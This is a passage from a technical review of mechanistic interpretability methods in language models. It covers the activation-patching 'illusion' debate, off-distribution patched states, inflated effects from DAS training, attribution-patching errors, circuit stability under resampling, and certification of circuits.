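| Residual stream: disconnected part of it | 13.9% | 0.4% |
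| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

If the logit difference falls by more than 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name. Patching the learned MLP direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, but patching the entire MLP activation, which includes that direction, raised it by 8%.

Makelov and colleagues recommend several checks, and the table includes two of them, removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching the whole component. A direction that really carries the signal should keep most of its effect when the disconnected part is removed. The residual stream direction did, but the MLP direction did not. Another check compares how well each part distinguishes the two name orders on ordinary prompts. In the MLP, the disconnected part separated them clearly and the readable part much less so, a pattern roughly like that of h₁ and h₂. Makelov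 and colleagues also traced which heads write to the residual stream direction and found that only the S-Inhibition Heads' output along it differed between the two name orders.

Two more experiments make it unlikely that the MLP result is an accident of training. In the first, the test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that were absent from the training prompts, so the direction was not just overfitted to its examples. In the second, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and trained a new direction, which lowered the logit difference even more than the original had. The effect therefore seems to depend on the block's location between the two groups of heads, not on anything the block has learned. They expect such directions in any MLP block that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

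This may also explain Hase and colleagues' finding that fact editing works in layers where causal tracing doesn't locate the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. Removing the disconnected part of that direction cut the intervention's success score to below 0.001, where 1 is complete success, so these edits may rely on a dormant route too.

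### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue mainly that an activation normally varies in directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation can have a large disconnected part. Their example is h₃, the neuron that actually carries the signal in the small network. Patching along its readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the full change. Even h₃ would therefore count as illusory by the first check.

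But the 20% comes from the vector's length. The readable part has a length of 0.45, and patching along a vector shorter than 1 multiplies the effect by the square of its length, here 0.2. Makelov and colleagues' code first rescales the vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues mention this in a footnote and say that rescaling makes the problem worse, but in this example it removes the problem, because the rescaled patch moves the output to 5.

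That doesn't fix the check in the small network, because the mixed direction passes it too. A network with a single output reads only one direction, (0, 2, 1) in this case, so h₃ and the mixed direction have identical readable parts after rescaling. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect and h₃ keeps only 20%, the opposite of what the check should show. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions when the network has only one output. GPT-2's MLP has a 768-dimensional output, so readable parts can differ there, and the check gave clearly different results for the MLP and the residual stream.

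The reply by Wu and colleagues is stronger on the choice of coordinates. They compare the small network to the function x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways. Rotating the axes of the hidden layer turns the mixed direction into an ordinary neuron that carries the input, and the original axes are not mathematically special. Makelov and colleagues make the same point in an appendix and concede that their labels are artificial in this network. But they argue that a comparable rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, and that researchers have good reasons to treat those as separate parts.

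Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence. They take an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and they point out that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when almost nothing has changed. If the patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%. That is true, but GPT-2 small starts from an average logit difference of about 3.3 on these prompts, so removing 46.7% of it is a substantial shift. Makelov and colleagues reply to the accuracy objection that several heads normally share the position signal, so one component needn't change the answer by itself. The objection to Makelov and colleagues' factual recall experiment is more damaging. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, and such a direction may only insert the one answer it was trained on.

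#### What the two groups disagree about

They largely agree on the facts. When Wu and colleagues reran DAS on IOI, the interchange accuracy was 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They also concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the name's position, and they traced most of the signal to the layer's attention heads.

A patch can work in a component the model doesn't seem to use. Wu and colleagues say they would treat a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". This is a reasonable reading of what the patch can reveal about the rest of the network, because the later heads evidently respond to a position signal even when it comes from an unusual source. But the patch is weak evidence about the MLP itself, because random weights worked at least as well. It shows that a certain activation in the MLP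 is sufficient to shift the answer, but it would be wrong to conclude that GPT-2 keeps the name's position there. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* takes much the same view, and adds that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even when the account of its mechanism fails.

The case against the MLP still has one gap, because patching the whole activation would also have little effect if the MLP contained two real position signals that cancelled each other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely, since the signals would have to cancel almost exactly in many different blocks.

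### States that ordinary inputs do not produce

On ordinary inputs, the hidden neurons of the small network always have the form (x, 0, x), so the patched state (3, 2, 1) is off-distribution. Noise on a prompt may have a similar effect, but here the unusual state came from combining two ordinary runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the activations for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that the only convex shape that avoids this problem is a box aligned with the patched coordinates.

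They also measured the shift in Llama-based language models for three common methods, including a version of DAS. With all three, the patched activations were farther from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

Such a shift can be harmless, for example if it lies in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer's output. If later layers use only the sign of a number, it doesn't matter that the patch makes the number unusually small. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a shift is harmless depends on the claim being made. A shift that leaves a layer's output unchanged can still invalidate a claim about an individual weight within the layer.

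The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, parts of the network that ordinary inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three units, each of which outputs 0 unless its input is positive. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than 0. Each class contains two kinds of input. The experimenter subtracts class B's average activation from class A's and adds the result to a class B activation, to try to make the network classify it as A.

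| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would take the first patch's success as evidence for the wrong mechanism. In an extended version of the network, the same patch gives class A as intended in some contexts, but in others the hidden pathway leads to a third class that the context alone would not have produced. Finding every such case would require testing every context.

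#### Training patches to stay close to natural states

To reduce the divergence between patched and natural activations, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the DAS training objective. For each patch, they average natural activations in which the relevant variables have the values the patch should produce, then penalise the patched activation's distance from that average. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy.

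They also tested a variant that uses only the distance penalty, applied to the directions of interest, on artificial data with ten classes. This lowered the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. Interchange accuracy was above 99% with either objective, but when they trained on one group of classes and tested on another, the directions found with the penalty worked better than those found by ordinary DAS. Divergence in training predicted much of the loss in accuracy on the new classes.

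Grant and colleagues present this penalty as a first step. It reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. Its targets may also be a problem, because they are averages of natural states, and such an average isn't necessarily a natural state. In Grant and colleagues' three-unit network, for example, the average of the two natural class A activations gives a sum of 0, so the network doesn't assign it to class A.

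### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In the IOI table, patching the learned direction in the residual stream lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while replacing the whole stream lowered it by 123.6%. Several published results show the same pattern. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that most of this excess comes from the way DAS trains the direction, so the larger effect does not by itself show that the direction isolates the information more cleanly.

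Let Δ be the difference between the source activation and the current one. Let w be the gradient, which gives the change in the output for a small change in each coordinate of the activation. To first order, that is, treating the later layers as linear over the range of the patch, the effects are

effect of patching everything = w · Δ

effect of patching along d = (w · d) × (d · Δ)

If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching along each direction add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number.

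Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in two dimensions. The two prompts differ only in the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output depends equally on both coordinates, so w = (1, 1). The direction halfway between Δ and w is (0.924, 0.383).

| Patch | Change in the activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Along (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | +1.207 |
| Along the perpendicular direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
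| Whole activation | (1, 0) | +1.000 |

Patching along the first direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation because it also moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although that coordinate is the same on both prompts. The perpendicular patch moves that coordinate back by the same amount. The information lies entirely along (1, 0), so the first direction doesn't isolate it more cleanly, and nothing in the network opposes the signal.

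If the output depended only on the second coordinate, so that w = (0, 1), patching the whole activation would have no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w would still have an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe, but it is a different problem from inflation. In the three-neuron network, the mixed direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so comparing effect sizes would not expose the illusion. The residual stream direction for IOI has a larger effect than the whole activation, but it passed the checks on its mechanism.

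#### Changing only the training objective

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of the source prompt's answer. Even a run on the source prompt rarely reaches full certainty, so this loss favours directions that overshoot, making the model more certain than the source run does. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared it with a squared error that penalises overshooting and undershooting equally. They first did this at the readout, the last state before the output. Patching the whole state there reproduces the source run exactly, so the patch's effect equals the total effect of switching the prompt, which they call T.

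The experiments covered 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion weights. When the direction was trained with cross-entropy, its effect exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect was between 1.64 T and 3.00 T, depending on the model. Training from the same random starting directions with a squared error aimed at T typically gave an effect within 3% of T. The same state therefore contains directions with a wide range of effects, and the size of a learned effect mostly reflects the training objective the experimenter chose.

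Inside the network, patching one position usually has a much smaller effect than T, and the experimenter has to measure it. In six small models, cross-entropy DAS produced a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Training with a squared error toward T didn't fix this, because T is the wrong target for a position that contributes only part of the effect. When the target was instead the whole-state effect measured at each location, patching the learned direction had an effect close to it.

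The running example uses Qwen2.5-0.5B and the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", which the model has to sum up as "great" or "terrible". The source prompt is a negative review. Patching the DAS direction at the readout had an effect of 2.98 T. At the word "cherished" in layer 10, replacing the whole state moved the answer by 0.09 T, while patching the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 T. Repeating the DAS patch there with all later attention weights held at their original values reduced its effect to 0.09 T, so nearly all of the DAS patch's extra effect at that word came from making later positions attend to it more than they normally would.

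#### The CausalGym ranking

The same comparison changes how to interpret the results of CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating information by how far their patches move the model's answer. DAS ranks first, with published scores typically 2.1 to 3.1 times those of the whole-state patch, which the benchmark reports as a baseline.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in the released code, which swaps the token positions of the two prompts and affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS beat the whole-state patch in all 90 published results, while the other methods did so in only 76 of 600. After they corrected the code and retrained DAS at five model sizes, it still beat the whole-state patch on all 19 affected tasks. DAS therefore does produce larger effects, but its lead consists mostly of effects beyond what the whole-state patch produces at the same places,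 so it doesn't show that DAS locates information better.

#### A check to report with learned effects

They propose three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same location, with its uncertainty. Inside the network, also try patching the location together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger contribution.
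2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference isn't clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating each patch with attention held fixed. In the movie review, the word "cherished" fails the second step with a ratio of 8.5. The second "I" in layer 16 falls under the third step, because patching the learned direction there has a small effect of 0.048 T, while patching the whole state has almost none.

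The reference also has weaknesses. Patching the whole state at one position still combines two prompts in a single run, and the result can be as unusual as that of patching along one direction. In Pythia-410m, replacing the states at two words of a review moved the answer by about 120% of T, further than replacing the entire prompt did. The first step tries only pairs, so a location that matters only in combination with two others would have no measurable effect. A reference of zero can mean either that the network ignores a location or that two contributions cancel there, so Tanyel and Ayvaz do not claim to have settled the argument over the MLP in layer 8.

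## Circuits rediscovered from resampled data and other settings

The circuit an automatic search finds depends on the prompts and settings used in the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated one kind of search many times on the IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. When they resampled the prompts, pairs of circuits for the same task and model had an average overlap of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the settings sometimes produced circuits that shared almost no edges.

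### From edge scores to a circuit

For each prompt, the search first scores every edge by how much noising that edge changes the output. It then averages each edge's scores over all prompts. Finally, it uses these averages to select edges, subject to rules about how many to keep and how they must connect.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if the three inputs of each attention head count separately, so scoring them exactly on 100 prompts takes more than three million patched runs. Most researchers instead estimate the scores by attribution patching, which needs a clean run, a corrupted run and one gradient computation per prompt:

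estimated effect = g · (a′ − a)

Here a and a′ are the activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and g is the gradient of the metric in the clean run. The formula assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate as at the clean activation. The method is called edge attribution patching (EAP) when applied to edges.

A variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m points between the two prompts:

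estimated effect = (1/m) × (g₁ + … + gₘ) · (a′ − a)

To compute gₖ, the experimenter moves the input embeddings part of the way from the clean prompt to the corrupted one and takes the gradient there.

The earlier example in which later layers square the sum of r and h shows how these estimates differ. Both r and h are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the experimenter wants to know the effect of corrupting h.

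| Method | Gradient with respect to h | Estimated change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patch | Not needed | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| Attribution patching | 4, from the clean run | −4 |
| Integrated gradients, moving only h | Falls from 4 to 2, average 3 | −3 |
| EAP-IG, moving the whole input | Falls from 4 to 0, average 2 | −2 |

Attribution patching overshoots because the gradient shrinks as h falls. Moving only h gives the exact answer, but it requires separate runs for every component, so the method is no longer fast. EAP-IG moves r as well, so in this example its estimate is halfway between the noising effect of 3 and the denoising effect of 1. Two estimators can measure somewhat different effects, so they can rank edges differently even with unlimited data.

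### Where the gradient estimate errs

The error of attribution patching comes mainly from the layers after the patched component, according to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They write the exact effect as

exact effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. In the example above, the second derivative is 2 and δ is −1, so the middle term is +1 and corrects −4 to −3. Some earlier corrections used only the curvature of the component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it.

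Their correction computes the middle term with one extra backward pass. If the patch is so large that this overshoots, they split it into several smaller steps. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
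| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for IOI in two of the three models and hardly at all for factual recall in Gemma. Errors of this size can change which heads a circuit includes. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 of the IOI circuit ranks 7th by exact patching, 27th by attribution patching, and 12th by attribution patching with the correction. A search that used attribution patching and kept the top 20 heads would therefore include it only with the correction.

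Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that averaging over many prompts doesn't remove such errors, because a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. They measured some effects exactly on a set of calibration prompts, then added each component's average error to its estimates on other prompts. For factual completion, this cut the error of the averaged effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. But for IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, possibly because they had calibrated mostly on components with large estimates, whose errors may be unrepresentative.

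Zhang and colleagues also corrected estimates on single prompts, where many components' errors have the same sign. They measured a small sample of neurons exactly, then shifted the estimates for all the other neurons by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this gave 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

Stability tests can also miss recurring errors. If attribution patching underrates head 4.11 on nearly every prompt, circuits found from resampled data will all leave it out.

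### How much the scores vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge scores for GPT-2 small on IOI and the greater-than task. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. When they approximated the scores with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds variation. They conclude that an edge's importance is a random variable rather than a fixed property, and that finding a stable circuit from a finite sample is precarious.

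The averages are less uncertain than this may suggest, because the standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean for an edge whose standard deviation is half its mean, and 10% if the two are equal. That is precise enough to separate a strong edge from a weak one. The instability probably starts in the selection step, where many edges have averages close to the cut-off and a small change decides which of them enter the circuit.

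### The bootstrap and the Jaccard index

Ideally, researchers would test how much a circuit depends on its prompts by collecting many new datasets. The bootstrap approximates this with a single dataset. The experimenter draws as many prompts as the dataset contains, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. On average, a resampled set includes about 63% of the original prompts. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 such sets for each model and task and repeated the whole circuit search on each.

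They compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Suppose that a dataset has four prompts and the search keeps the best two of three edges:

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

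The search keeps A and B. A bootstrap sample might consist of prompts 2, 2, 3 and 4. B's average then falls to 3 and C's rises to 4.25, so the search keeps A and C. The two circuits share one edge out of three, so their Jaccard index is 0.33.

The index falls faster than the share of common edges. Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges at an index of 0.56 and 89% at an index of 0.8.

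### Overlap on resampled, new and reworded prompts

Méloux and colleagues also searched on new datasets from the same kind of source and on paraphrased prompts. These are the mean overlaps with EAP-IG:

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
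| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Reported mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The three means don't cover the same cases, because the agreement prompts were too simple to paraphrase. On the five cases that all three columns share, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the bootstrap looks even worse by comparison. The perfect scores for GPT-2 small on agreement are less impressive than they look, because that circuit has only one edge.

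New datasets gave much more overlap than the bootstrap, which is odd because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate new datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that specific edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But in their results, circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers, also differed between the two settings. For IOI in the two Llama models, the error was 0.66 and 0.69 under the bootstrap, but only 0.15 and 0.22 on new datasets.

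They take the high bootstrap error as a sign that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data. However, the same search on the original prompts gave errors of 0.65 and 0.69, so resampling didn't cause the high error. The original IOI prompts apparently differ from the new ones in some way that makes the search less successful in Llama. This difference could also explain part of the gap in overlap.

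### Changing the settings of the search

Méloux and colleagues next kept the prompts fixed and compared seven settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The settings differed in the estimator, the way of combining scores across prompts, and the replacement value. For each task, they measured every circuit's overlap with a "median" circuit, which matched at least one of the seven circuits.

On the greater-than task, the lowest overlap was 0.086, between a circuit of 10 edges and the median circuit of 28, which shared 3 of their 35 distinct edges. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 0.36, so part of the disagreement comes from the difference in size. On IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between circuits of 9 and 6 edges that shared one edge.

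On the greater-than task, six of the seven circuits had an error of about 0.20, so circuits that shared few edges did equally well. On IOI, by contrast, all seven had errors between 0.69 and 0.82. Because none of them reproduced the model's behaviour, their disagreement is not very surprising.

Overlaps were even lower in other models. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, one setting produced a circuit of 21 edges that did not include the single edge found under most other settings. The two circuits had errors of 0.05 and 0.06.

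Varying several settings together on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits. Only four edges appeared in more than 80% of them, according to the listed frequencies (a caption gives seven, which is the correct number for 70%). But only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so every search excluded the remaining edges, which make up nearly 99% of the network.

Méloux and colleagues also replaced the corrupted prompts with noise on the embeddings and varied its strength from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at a strength of around 0.2. They conclude that the circuit depends on the strength of the corruption. That is plausible, but they seem to have measured the overlap between circuits found at the same strength. Comparing a circuit found with weak noise to one found with strong noise would test the conclusion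 more directly.

### Three explanations for unstable circuits

**Sampling error** is the simplest explanation, and more prompts would reduce it. If edges B and C in the small example have different true average effects, a large enough dataset will almost always rank them correctly. Bootstrapping at several dataset sizes would show whether the overlap rises towards 1.

**Real differences between prompts** remain even in a large dataset. For example, GPT-2 small appears to use different signals for the two name orders in IOI. A large dataset then gives a stable average, but the circuit found from it may not describe any single prompt well. The exact edge scores contain no approximation error, so their variation is real, but it doesn't prove that the mechanism changes. If every edge has twice the effect on prompts where the model is confident, the scores will vary a lot while the ranking of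 the edges stays the same.

**Non-identifiability** means that several circuits satisfy the criteria equally well, so they can't be told apart even with unlimited data. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this in networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

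They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of the 85 circuits as logic gates. One can build XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 across the whole network.

The count of 85 probably overstates the number of competing explanations, because adding a harmless neuron to a perfect circuit produces another circuit that counts as perfect. Méloux and colleagues respond that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

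As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because it left the network with less spare capacity.

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model. In their 2025 study, Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any valid circuit. These networks differ greatly from language models, and the researchers accept that the problem might be smaller in language models, but they think anyone who expects this should show why.

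They also discuss whether it matters that two incompatible circuits can pass the same tests. Any circuit that works may be enough for predicting or controlling a network, but the incompatibility is a problem for someone who wants to know how the network computes its answer.

The language-model results don't settle which explanation is right. In the 2026 study, Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it. Some of GPT-2 small's overlap scores fell into separate clusters, as they would if the search alternated between a few distinct circuits, though a few borderline edges could also produce such clusters. The greater-than circuits with equal errors and few common edges are better evidence of non-identifiability, because they perform alike. But an error of 0.20 is a loose standard, and many circuits may meet it but fail a stricter one.

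### The proposed bar of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much a circuit changes under bootstrap resampling. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Only one of their eight cases meets this threshold, a one-edge circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small.

In that case, the circuit is perfectly stable under resampling, yet another setting gave a circuit with no edge in common and almost the same error. A circuit containing every edge in the model would also score 1, as would one that attribution patching's errors distorted in the same way on every prompt. The bar therefore tests only for sensitivity to the sample, so it should be used with a faithfulness score.

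The index also gives every edge the same weight, so a circuit may score badly even if its strongest edges stay the same and only the weak ones change. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that future methods describe a distribution over circuits instead of naming one. Listing how often each edge appears in the resampled circuits would be an easy first step and would show readers which edges they can rely on.

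They also recommend justifying the settings, reporting how the circuit changes when the settings vary, and testing several forms or strengths of corruption. This takes more work than a bootstrap, but the largest disagreements in their study came from the settings. They tested only EAP and its variants, but expect similar trouble with other methods that average scores and then select edges.

### Certifying which components belong

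In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) go beyond measuring stability and try to guarantee it. Their method works with any search algorithm. It deletes each prompt with probability p, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if more than a fraction τ of the runs select it, and as outside the circuit if more than τ of the runs leave it out. Otherwise, it abstains and omits the component.

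The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all r of the edited prompts, and then the edits make no difference. The share of runs that select a component can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. A share that starts above τ stays above one half if

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½, or r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p

For IOI in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.9 and p = 0.95, which gives r = 9. Nine edits can change the share by at most 0.37.

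This proves less than the paper's stated theorem, which is that the certified decision itself stays the same. A component selected in 92% of runs could drop to 55% after nine edits. It would still win a majority vote, which is what the proof covers, but it would fall below the 90% needed for certification, so a new search would omit it. Components on which the method first abstained could also enter the circuit, so the circuit can change within the certified range.

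The high deletion rates also leave few prompts in each run. Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts per language task, so deleting 95% leaves about five. For the other two tasks, they deleted 99%, which leaves about one prompt on average and none in more than a third of runs, unless the software prevents this. At that rate, an edge must be selected on almost any prompt to be certified, so the method leaves out edges that the model uses for only some prompts. If a model used one edge for half of the prompts and another for the rest, the runs with a single prompt would select each edge about half of the time, and the method would certify neither.

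The certified circuits performed well in isolation. For IOI, a certified circuit with 12.9% of the edges gave the right answer on every test prompt, whereas ordinary EAP-IG needed 30% of the edges to do the same. The certified circuit still had about 4,200 edges, while the GPT-2 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found for IOI had around 20 edges and an error of about 0.11.

The paper's largest gains in accuracy are for image classifiers, but these gains are harder to interpret because each circuit represents one class and is tested only on images of that class. A circuit that always predicted its own class would score 100%. On one set of difficult images, the certified circuits reached 94% while the full model reached 7%, so the circuits evidently don't reproduce the model's behaviour there.

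Certification takes little compute if the software saves each input's scores and repeats only the averaging and selection. For an image classifier with 101 layers, 1,000 runs took 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search. The same shortcut should make it possible to bootstrap methods such as EAP-IG with little compute. The largest language model that Anani and colleagues tested is GPT-2 small. Like the threshold of 0.8, the guarantee covers only stability, so an algorithm that returned the same ten edges for every dataset would still have them certified.

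### Certifying that a circuit agrees with its model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify what the circuit does instead of how it was selected. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. A verifier, which is a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs, then checks that the outputs of the original network and the circuit never differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

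One form of the guarantee covers every input in a small region around given examples, with the components outside the circuit fixed at constants such as zero. Another keeps the examples fixed and covers every set of values that those components could take on inputs in such a region. The second form directly addresses the choice of replacement value, but only for values that the network can produce in that region, which may not include zero.

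Ordinary circuits often lacked these properties. Of the circuits found by testing sampled inputs, 9.5% to 46.5% agreed with the model throughout the region, depending on the task. Of those found with zero or mean ablation, 33% to 63% passed with every permitted replacement value. The certified circuits passed in every case and were similar in size to the ordinary ones, but finding each one took 3 to 90 minutes, compared with less than a second for the ordinary search.

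| | Anani and colleagues | Hadad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they certify | Whether a component is selected | Agreement between circuit and model |
| Against which changes | A limited number of edits to the dataset | All inputs or replacement values in a small continuous region |
| Cost | 2.4 times one search, with saved scores | 3 to 90 minutes per circuit |
| Models tested | Image classifiers and GPT-2 small | Small image networks |

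Hadad and colleagues concede that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Text also has no obvious counterpart to a small region around an image, because changing even one word is a large step.

They also offer guarantees that a circuit contains nothing superfluous. Removing components one at a time until no more can go is not enough, as their example shows. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts, and it outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1:

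- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The output always equals x₂. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is correct and fails if any one part is removed, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is correct by itself. Hadad and colleagues prove that removing parts one at a time will not stop at a circuit that contains a smaller correct one, provided that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores lack this property, since adding a Negative Name Mover Head can make a circuit worse. Combining Hadad and colleagues' two guarantees provides the property under certain conditions.

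Even then, more than one circuit can pass the test. The circuit {v₂, v₄} also computes x₂, and neither part can be removed, so it passes just as {v₁} does. Choosing the smallest circuit would select {v₁} here, but if the network contained three copies of v₁ instead of one, its output would be the same and three one-part circuits would tie for smallest.

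## Circuits compared with random circuits and other tasks' circuits

Even if a circuit survives resampling, much of its measured importance can still come from its size, because removing any large set of components harms a model. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) contains an extreme example. Removing 18 layers of one type from Qwen3.5-0.8B raised its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, to about 268,000, while removing 18 layers at random raised it to about 1.7 million on average. Losing the chosen layers was therefore less harmful than losing a random set, although the first result alone would suggest that those layers are vital.

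A comparison with random heads can also strengthen a claim. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the outputs of five selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with zeros cut the model's score on school maths problems by 40.6%, and replacing them with their means cut it by 36.3%. Ablating five random heads cut it by only 6.0%, so the number of heads ablated can't explain the effect.

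*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applies a stricter control to a copying task in GPT-2. It selects five heads on one part of the data, measures their effect on another, and compares them with 1,000 random draws, including some from the same layers as the selected heads. Ablating the selected heads did more damage than ablating either kind of control set, with a p-value of 0.001, about the lowest that 1,000 draws allow. The same-layer controls rule out depth as the explanation.

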